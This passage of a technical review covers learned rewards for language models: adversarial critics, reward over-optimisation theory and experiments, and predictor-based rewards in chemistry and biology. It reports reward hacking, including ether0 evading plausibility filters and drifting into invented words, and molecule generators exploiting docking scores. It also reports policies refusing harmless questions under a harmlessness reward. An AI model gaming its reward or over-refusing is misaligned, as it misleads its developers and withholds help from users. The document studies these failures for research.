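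R-AIRL's reward also helps with reasoning tasks. Fanconi and colleagues drew 16 samples per question and returned the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice from the same samples in 26 of 27 settings, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the Qwen model that had done badly with token-by-token scores, but it brought that model's accuracy to only 55.7%.

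Critics trained on one dataset also helped on others. Using them to choose among a fine-tuned Qwen model's samples beat random choice in all 18 combinations tested, including those where the critic came from a different model family. Random choice is a low standard, however. Taking the most common answer became more competitive as the number of samples grew, and the best method overall was a vote that weighted each answer by its reward.

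RARO's critic compares answers in pairs, so Cai and colleagues used it to run a knockout tournament among sampled answers. The critic gives four verdicts on each pair, and the answer with more votes advances to the next round. With 16 samples per question, the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. On Countdown, the tournament raised the 1.5B model's accuracy to 75.0%.

### Does the critic judge quality or style?

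A critic can often distinguish an expert's answer from a policy's by style, without judging which is better. The expert might write shorter sentences, use different verbs or lay out equations in a particular way. *Inverse-RLignment* warns that a reward model can learn mainly these differences when its good and bad examples come from different models. One remedy in that paper is to take the bad examples from the original model and the good ones from the same model after fine-tuning on the expert's answers.

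RARO's rewards encourage the critic to look for stylistic clues. When both answers are right, the critic gets 0.55 for calling a tie but 1 for identifying the expert's answer, even if it does so from a habit of spacing or phrasing. The game partly corrects this, because the policy can get more reward by copying the habit, which makes the clue useless. Style is often easier to copy than correct reasoning, so the critic may eventually have to rely on substance. But there may always be another small difference to find, and training the policy to imitate style does little to improve its reasoning.

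Fanconi and colleagues studied the problem with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. They first trained a critic only to distinguish the expert's reasoning from the policy's. The critic's reward correlated more with an answer's format (0.28) than with its correctness (0.18). The policy trained on this reward solved 31% of the problems.

They then counted the policy's reasoning as good when it reached the expert's answer, so that both writing styles appeared among the good examples. Accuracy rose to 56%, and the reward's correlation with correctness rose to 0.47. Next, they added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so that the expert's style, too, appeared among both good and bad examples. The reward's correlation with correctness rose to 0.54, and its correlation with format fell to 0.11. The corrupted solutions barely changed the policy's accuracy, but when the reward was used to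 choose among samples, they increased its gain over random choice from 8 points to as much as 18.

Cai and colleagues did not run a comparable test on RARO. They removed one component at a time and measured the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
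| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so the effects of the tie option and the shared model are uncertain. The drop without written reasoning fits the idea that the critic normally works through the mathematics. Without that reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time, so the policy had nothing to learn from. None of these experiments changed the style of an answer while keeping its content the same.

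The tournament provides better evidence that the critic's choices in mathematics depend on substance, not just style. Both answers come from the policy, so the critic can't succeed by identifying the expert's. Its choices raised the 7B model's accuracy by more than ten points, which would be unlikely if they depended only on similarity to the expert's style. The answers are also short expressions or numbers, which leave little room for style.

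In the same test, choosing among samples with the critic helped less for poetry. The 7B model's win rate against the published poems stayed at 25.0%, and its average score from GPT-5 rose only from 77.3 to 79.2. The candidates may all have been about equally good, or the critic and GPT-5 may have preferred different ones. Style is part of what makes a poem good, so a critic that takes it into account isn't necessarily wrong. Cai and colleagues could not extract a clear set of criteria from the critic's explanations, and they note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training.

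## How far can a learned reward be optimised before it misleads?

A learned reward scores each answer with some error. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning favour overrated answers as well as good ones. The same is true of any learned score, including a prediction of a molecule's properties.

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an expected score of about 3.5 but an expected quality of only about 1.8, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors. If the scorer made no errors, the expected quality would be about 2.5.

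Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With independent normal errors and averages of zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

In the example, the two variances are equal, so on average half of any score is error. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has an expected score of 5.4 and an expected quality of 2.7. The score exaggerates the improvement, but drawing more answers still raises the expected quality of the one selected. Errors of this kind therefore can't explain over-optimisation, in which true quality falls.

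### Errors with heavy tails

Quality can fall if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose that quality is still standard normal, but that every error is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The expected quality of an answer is about 1.1 at a score of 5, about 0.4 at a score of 10, and 0.04 at a score of 100, which is hardly better than a random answer. It takes about a thousand draws to find a score of 10 and about a million to find a score of 100, so the expected quality of the best-of-N answer falls as N rises from a thousand to a million.

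Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose the learned reward is quality plus an independent error. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of answers whose reward exceeds a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is as light as a normal distribution's and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

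A KL penalty doesn't rule out this failure. With the errors above, the original policy writes an answer whose error exceeds a million about once in 10^18 attempts. A new policy could write such answers once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would be more than 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the original policy would be only about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. Training may not produce them, and the researchers think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together.

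They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open models, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Outputting its best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rare, extreme errors are still possible.

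A learned reward with light-tailed errors can still mislead if the errors depend on quality. In an example adapted from the same paper, answers with a quality between −1 and 1 are scored with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the very high scores go to overrated answers from the middle group, so even the strictest selection yields a quality of at most about 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence causes the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured two years earlier.

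### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a policy's answers at many stages, which would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

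The gold score rose and then fell. The researchers described it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy:

gold score with best-of-N = d(α − βd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d).

The gold score starts at zero. α and β depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later falls.

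For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. A random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of N has the probability density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 3.6 for 100 draws and 10.0 for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. For example, a policy that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero for every N.

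Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold score up to N = 60,000. On this curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted coefficients. The score returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 100 draws, all the improvement would be lost by about five million draws.

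Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method isn't a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

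Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, fitted their results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The study also found that correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation and might have made it worse, so length can't be the whole explanation.

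The gold model's scores are correct by definition in this design, which leaves out a second source of error, people's mistakes in judging answers. AISI warns that a reward model trained on flawed judgments can learn to give high scores to answers that are subtly wrong. A real reward model could therefore mislead sooner than Gao and colleagues' curves suggest.

### Why best-of-N fails when N is large

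Best-of-N can fail even when the reward model's scores are bounded and its average error is tiny. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. That answer is worthless but scores 1, and no other answer scores above 0.9. Best-of-100 returns the worthless answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

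Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in general in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (They are not the group that compared rule-based and model-based verifiers.) They measure the reward model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error on the original policy's answers. In the example, ε is 0.01.

They also use coverage, which describes how readily the original policy already writes good answers. It compares the original policy with any better policy that the developer would like to match. The coverage coefficient C is the average, over the better policy's answers, of each answer's probability under the better policy divided by its probability under the original one, so a low C is good. On the soda question, the original policy is right one time in twenty. A policy that gives only those right answers, in the same proportions, makes each of them 20 times as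 likely, so C is 20.

Leaving out constant factors, the average quality of best-of-N falls short of the better policy's by at most

C · log(1/ε) / N + ε√N,

once N is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks as N grows, because more draws are likelier to include a good answer. The second term grows, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was, including an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the second term is real, since in some cases the shortfall does grow in proportion to √N.

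A developer can choose N to balance the two terms, but in the worst case the shortfall is still proportional to ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than one proportional to √C · ε. Making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller would therefore shrink the best possible guaranteed shortfall by a factor of 1,000, but best-of-N's by a factor of only 100. Best-of-N comes close to the best guarantee when no single answer has a very high probability ratio and the developer chooses the right N. The right N can differ from question to question, and the developer usually has no way to know it.

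### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, lets the developer use a parameter, β, to set the strength of the selection independently of the number of draws. A larger β makes the method more cautious.

1. Draw N answers from the original policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the N answers is exactly 1.
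3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β). Answers that score below the cutoff get a weight of zero.
4. Go through a series of draws and accept each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. An answer with the highest possible score always passes. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra draw if none passes.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the method returns the top answer three-quarters of the time and the answer that scored 0.6 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the cutoff falls to 0.05 and the weights are 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9, so the choice stays closer to the original policy.

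The weights limit the damage from a rare error. When scores run from 0 to 1, no answer's weight can exceed 1 + 1/β, or 6 for β = 0.2. With accurate weights, the method returns the worthless answer from the earlier example at most 0.06% of the time, however many answers it draws. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of up to e^(1/β), or about 148.

With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, but that β depends on ε and C, which a developer doesn't normally know. Quality can still fall somewhat as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

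The researchers compared the two methods on GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They used four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over single answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
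| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, InferenceTimePessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain was on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. There, best-of-N improved at first, then became worse than a single answer. Dorner and colleagues proved that this can't happen on a right-or-wrong question with a concave ROC curve, so OASST's curve must have been non-concave on at least some questions.

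The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers used its best β but didn't choose the best N for best-of-N. A smaller N might have avoided much of the loss. Huang and colleagues expect its advantage to be larger on tasks with degrees of quality, such as writing proofs, but they left those tests for later work.

### What accuracy on held-out comparisons leaves out

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers that it didn't train on, and count how often it scores the better one higher. The reward model that gives its highest score to one worthless answer would be at least 99.98% accurate on pairs from the original policy, because only about one pair in 5,000 would include that answer. But a policy trained to maximise the reward model's score would end up writing that answer almost every time.

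A reward model has to be reliable on the answers that optimisation will lead to, which a developer doesn't have until training has begun. This is the lesson of both the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and the experiments with fine-tuned verifiers in mathematics.

Whether a test detects over-optimisation also depends on the questions it uses. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a strong emphasis on harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a second reward model, kept out of training, gave them negative scores. The problem did not arise on a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing is right, so a test on those requests alone would have missed it.

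A reward model's accuracy also doesn't show how useful it is for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. As the variance of those scores (the reward variance) shrinks, the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

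They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained several reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate one by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
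|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked answers perfectly but squeezed their scores into a narrow range raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one deliberately extreme, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. Accuracy matters more in longer training,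 because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward stops rising sooner and may then fall.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, not their spread, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The same reward model may therefore suit best-of-N but not reinforcement learning, or the reverse.

Experiments have also found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of question. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences also led to similar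 policies on 12 simulated control tasks.

How far a learned reward can be optimised depends partly on which answers it scores wrongly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that, for a limited training time, wrong scores on answers the policy almost never writes have little effect on reinforcement learning. Those answers must be rarer for the result to hold over longer training. The same errors can mislead best-of-N sampling once N is large enough for such answers to appear among the samples.

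Some mistakes in a learned reward help training. If a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, an accurate reward can draw it toward the mediocre ones and keep it there for a long time. A reward that underrates the mediocre answers avoids this. For the same reason, partial credit can slow training when the policy is much more likely to write a partly right answer than a fully right one. Shang and colleagues used these results to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. The new measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

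### Which remedies work?

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. It works because the gold score rises before it falls, as Gao and colleagues' curves show. DeepSeek similarly limited preference rewards to the end of R1's training. But the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has peaked, so a developer needs another measure to know when to stop. The most direct measure is new human judgments. A second reward model is cheaper, and it revealed the refusals in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, but it will miss any error it shares with the first.

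The evidence for KL penalties is weaker than their popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty raised the proxy score for a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score. Its effect was about the same as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In theory, a KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors have heavy tails or depend on quality, and Huang and colleagues note that it can fall short of the best guarantee at any strength. Their alternative penalty, based on the coverage coefficient, has a better guarantee but only modest experimental support so far.

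Bounded rewards prevent the extreme failure that heavy tails cause, but they don't prevent over-optimisation, as the worthless answer with a score of 1 shows. They can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a trading agent whose capped reward would give it no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, which helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the example with normal errors, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the expected quality of the best of 100 answers from 1.8 to 2.2. If all four models shared half of their error variance, the figure would be 2.0, and adding more models would barely improve it. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons probably share many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward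 hacking". Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles may also make very low reward variance less likely, but they didn't test this.

Fresh labels on the policy's own answers address the cause of the problem most directly, because they train the reward model on the answers that optimisation has started to produce. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. At a given total distance d, the gold score would be β·d·log k higher than with one round. The formula also implies that four rounds would quadruple the highest gold score, which is probably too optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction, and they expected it to fail for large k.

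Razin and colleagues' results provide some direct support. Of their learned reward models, the one trained only on the policy's answers was the least accurate on the dataset's answers but the most accurate on the policy's. Models that were accurate on the dataset's answers but not on the policy's trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. However, the researchers collected all the labels from another reward model, and did so only once, before training began. RARO goes further, since its critic keeps training on the policy's latest answers and needs no new human labels. When people have to supply the labels, each round costs money and takes time, and any mistakes they make consistently will remain in every new reward model.

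## Can a predictive model stand in for laboratory experiments?

In chemistry and biology, correcting a learned reward with fresh labels requires laboratory measurements. An experiment is the real verifier of a claim such as "this molecule dissolves well in water", but it is far too slow to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In the last stage of its training, a 2025 chemistry model called ether0 wrote about 1.3 million answers in four days (four answers to each of 768 questions at each of 434 steps). A laboratory that made and tested 1,000 molecules a day would need more than three and a half years to check them all.

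Experiments also produce errors, and false positives can outnumber real hits when few molecules are active. If 1% of a collection is active against a disease, and a test detects 90% of the active molecules but gives a positive result for 1% of the inactive ones, more than half of the apparent hits are false. Repeating the test can remove most of the false hits, but it takes more time and money.

Developers therefore train against substitutes for laboratory experiments. Exact rules can check a few things, such as the number of atoms in a molecule. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) explain in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* that physical simulations are generally accurate but can take a lot of computing time. Developers usually choose a predictor, a model trained on earlier measurements. It runs in a fraction of a second,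 but it can mislead in the same ways as other learned rewards.

### How ether0 earns its reward

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation FutureHouse built ether0 from Mistral-Small-24B, an open language model. Ether0 reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule or a reaction in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). The preprint reports 640,730 training questions, and the conference version reports 577,790. The shares in the table come from the preprint.

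| Source of the reward | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules or a recorded answer | about 68% | Propose a molecule with a given formula, or name the product of a known reaction |
| Learned predictors | about 29% | Make a molecule more soluble, or find a reaction that produces it |
| Multiple-choice questions with measured answers | about 2.5% | Choose the molecule that enters the brain most easily |

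Two tasks depend on neural networks as predictors. In solubility editing, the policy changes a molecule, KDESol predicts the new solubility, and a program checks constraints such as keeping the molecule's central framework. In retrosynthesis, the policy proposes a one-step reaction to make a target molecule. Every ingredient must appear in suppliers' catalogues, and the Molecular Transformer must predict that the reaction produces the target.

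No predictor accurately estimates some molecular properties, such as smell or toxicity. For these, Narayanan and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about molecules with existing measurements. The answers therefore come from experiments, but the policy can only choose among known molecules, and there are only about 16,000 questions.

The predictor tasks are not fully based on physical experiments, although the researchers describe all their questions and answers that way. The success of a solubility edit is judged by KDESol's output, not a measurement. The researchers generated the retrosynthesis targets by applying standard reaction templates to catalogue ingredients, so they expected chemists to be able to make these molecules.

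DeepSeek-R1 supplied the first 14,021 examples of reasoning, but it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks, so training started from a low level. The researchers trained seven specialist models with GRPO, fine-tuned one general model on 186,010 of their answers, and then trained that model on all the tasks at once. In up to 90% of the groups in a batch, every answer received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. In one test, reusing questions that had recently produced mixed results kept the share of useful groups above 40%, compared with nearly 20% without reuse.

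### ether0 against chemists and other models

ether0 had the highest accuracy in every category of question without multiple-choice options. The comparison included general models such as OpenAI's o1, chemistry models such as ChemDFM and TxGemma, and four human experts. The experts could use drawing software but not databases or the internet, so the result doesn't show how ether0 compares with chemists working normally. ether0 had also practised these kinds of question, under the same rules that marked the test. On multiple-choice questions, its advantage disappeared: it scored 50.1%, against 52.2% for o1.

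The best evidence comes from predicting reaction products, because the predictions can be checked against recorded products. After training on 46,000 reactions, ether0 predicted 70% of the held-out products correctly. The Molecular Transformer scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, but below 30% when the researchers retrained it on ether0's smaller dataset. Part of ether0's advantage must come from the chemistry its base model had learned from text.

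The retrosynthesis reward relies on the Molecular Transformer as its verifier, and that model predicted the wrong product for more than a third of ether0's test reactions. Its false-positive rate in retrosynthesis could be much lower, because a bad reaction is rewarded only if the wrong prediction matches the target, and the targets come from standard reactions. But a policy can search for ingredients that produce this mistake. A high retrosynthesis score therefore shows that the Molecular Transformer predicts the target products from the proposed ingredients, but a chemist would have to run the reactions to show that they work.

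### Peroxides, hydrazines and nitro groups

Early versions of the reward had obvious exploits. When a question specified the number of oxygen atoms, the policy added peroxides, in which two oxygen atoms bond to each other. To raise predicted solubility, it added hydrazines, which contain a bonded pair of nitrogen atoms. The researchers tried to exclude implausible molecules with handwritten rules, machine learning models and a standard drug-likeness score called QED, but the policy learned to evade all of them.

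A stricter check worked better. The researchers collected molecules that chemists had made and stored every ring and every small group of atoms (an atom and its neighbours up to two bonds away) in a compact lookup table. An answer passes only if all its rings and groups are in the table. This makes the reward safer but limits originality somewhat, because the check also rejects sound molecules with rings that nobody has reported.

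Even then, the policy used too many nitro groups. These are common in chemistry, so they pass the check, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. An answer with a nitro group can still be correct, so instead of marking such answers wrong, the researchers removed them from the examples for the general model. In the last 50 training steps, they also gave a bonus to correct answers without undesirable groups. As with the coding environments, the developers could fix only the problems they had noticed.

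The reward didn't measure the quality of the reasoning, which got worse. *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's announcement of the model, reports that longer training made the reasoning more alien, and that the model invented words such as "reductamol" and kept using them. After the researchers filtered out reasoning with Arabic characters, the model began to use Cyrillic ones.

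### Training on a virtual cell

ether0 could use exact rules for most of its questions. *rbio1* (Istrate and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for biology, where such rules are scarce. Its main task concerns perturbations, experiments in which a biologist disrupts one gene in a cell and measures how other genes respond. A question might ask whether disrupting gene A changes the activity of gene B in a certain type of cell.

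The developers trained the model in two ways. In reinforcement learning with experimental model feedback (RLEMF), the reward comes from a virtual cell model, which simulates how cells behave and predicts the result of the experiment. In reinforcement learning from prior knowledge (RLPK), an answer gets a higher reward if it fits what biologists already know. Both methods use "soft" verifiers, which only approximate the truth. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that the developers started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained it with GRPO.

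A policy trained on a predictor's probabilities can learn the predictor's errors. Suppose a virtual cell model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" a probability of 30%, and the policy's reward is the probability of the answer it chooses. Always answering "yes" gives an average reward of 0.70, while answering "yes" 70% of the time gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. The policy with the highest reward therefore always chooses the answer the model rates more likely, even when the margin is small or the answer is wrong.

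Real training stops short of this optimum, which can help. If the predictor's mistakes are random across the questions, a small model may learn the general pattern without the mistakes and become more accurate than the predictor. But if the predictor consistently underestimates the effect of one family of genes, the model will learn that error too, because it is also a pattern.

A policy that designs molecules can search for inputs that the predictor scores wrongly, because it chooses those inputs itself. rbio1 has much less opportunity to do this, because the developer chooses which genes to ask about and each question has a fixed answer. It can still inherit the predictor's errors.

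A model can also easily answer a yes-or-no question correctly for the wrong reason. *DC-W2S* (2026), a study of rewards for biological reasoning, therefore proposes scoring each reasoning step with a learned model. Checking steps takes experts a lot of time, so the method learns from labels that are easy to get but unreliable, and uses agreement between them to decide which to trust.

*rbio1* reports the best results to date on PerturbQA, a set of questions about gene perturbations, without any additional experimental data for training. This shows that predictions can be useful for training, but not that they are as good as measurements. To test that, a developer would have to train the same model on measured answers to the same questions. Swamy and colleagues' information argument suggests that measurements should work better where they exist, because a predictor trained on them can't add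 information to them. RLPK can add some, since prior knowledge may come from other experiments. A predictor's practical advantage is that it can answer questions nobody has tested, but its mistakes on those questions are also the hardest to detect.

### Molecules that exploit their predictors

Chemists encountered this problem before they trained reasoning models. In computer-aided molecule design, a generator proposes molecules, a scoring function rates them, and the generator learns to raise the rating. *Domain-Agnostic Molecular Generation with Chemical Feedback* (2023) points out that one common score, penalised logP, tends to rise steadily with the length of the molecule. A generator can therefore improve its score just by making longer molecules.

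Physical simulations have similar weaknesses. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a generator that optimised only the docking score for the protein ClpP and produced greasy molecules that the researchers considered unreasonable. The best molecules from three other generators scored only about 0.22 to 0.32 for drug-likeness on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that those generators also exploited the docking program.

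It can be impossible to tell an exploit from a discovery without an experiment. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, discusses language models trained to improve a computed binding score. The models removed negatively charged groups from molecules, which improved the score by 26.1 kcal/mol on average. The reviewer notes that this improvement could reflect real chemistry or a fault in the scoring function, and that the preprint doesn't show which.

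In 2019, Renz and colleagues designed an experiment to detect exploits without a laboratory. They split a set of measured molecules into two halves and trained three models to predict whether a molecule is active against a protein. The first model, trained on one half, guides the generator. The second is trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third is trained on the other half. If a molecule's high score reflects real activity, all three models should agree. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeated the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022) and disputed its interpretation.

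In tests with three kinds of generator and three target proteins, the guiding predictor's score kept rising while the other two predictors' scores levelled off far below it, and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting peculiarities of the guiding predictor or its training data. They suggested stopping optimization when the other two scores stop rising, though this requires holding back a large part of the data.

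Langevin and colleagues tested whether the predictors agreed on ordinary molecules. They set aside a tenth of the data before training and added close chemical relatives of those molecules to get smoother estimates. The predictors disagreed even on these molecules. For the protein EGFR, the molecules that the guiding predictor scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the predictor trained on the other half of the data. A generator that produced only ordinary molecules would therefore have shown a similar gap. When Langevin and colleagues chose tasks on which the predictors agreed better on ordinary molecules, the failure didn't appear.

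Their explanation resembles the calculation with normal errors. Selecting high scores also selects positive errors, and a second predictor with different errors doesn't confirm the high scores. Such errors were likely because each dataset contained only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were labeled active, and some of those labels were questionable.

The dispute affects the choice of remedy, because better data would fix weak predictors, while a generator that exploits good predictors needs limits on its search. Langevin and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out exploitation, and they acknowledge that generators often produce unstable molecules or ones that nobody can make. Comparing the three predictors also can't reveal an error they all share.

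Recent studies still use predictors to measure success. In *Deciphering Scientific Reasoning Steps from Outcome Data for Molecule Optimization* (2026), a model gets 20 attempts to improve several properties of a molecule at once, and succeeds if predictors rate at least one attempt as better on every property. One of the predictors has an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. But if the predictors together wrongly approved each useless attempt with an independent 5% probability, a model that never improved anything would still be counted as successful 64% of the time.

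### Keeping the search where predictors work

A predictor is most reliable for molecules like those it learned from, so one remedy is to keep the generated molecules similar to them. *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (2020) does this by building new molecules from parts of known active ones. For the protein GSK3β, its molecules scored 6.9 on a measure of distance from known active ones, compared with 28.6 for REINVENT, which builds molecules from scratch. The difference was much smaller when the molecules had to act on two proteins at once (25.5 compared with 36.8).

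Yoshizawa and colleagues' DyRAMO explicitly limits each predictor to an applicability domain, the region in which it should be reliable. A molecule is inside the domain if its Tanimoto similarity to at least one of the predictor's training molecules reaches a threshold ρ. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

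With several predictors, a molecule has to be inside every domain. Let v_i be the desirability of the molecule's predicted value for property i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_i the importance of that property. The reward is

(v₁^w₁ × … × v_n^w_n)^(1/(w₁ + … + w_n)) if the molecule is inside all n domains, and 0 otherwise.

If three equally important properties have desirabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.71. If the molecule is even slightly too unusual for one of the predictors, the reward drops to zero, however good the predictions are.

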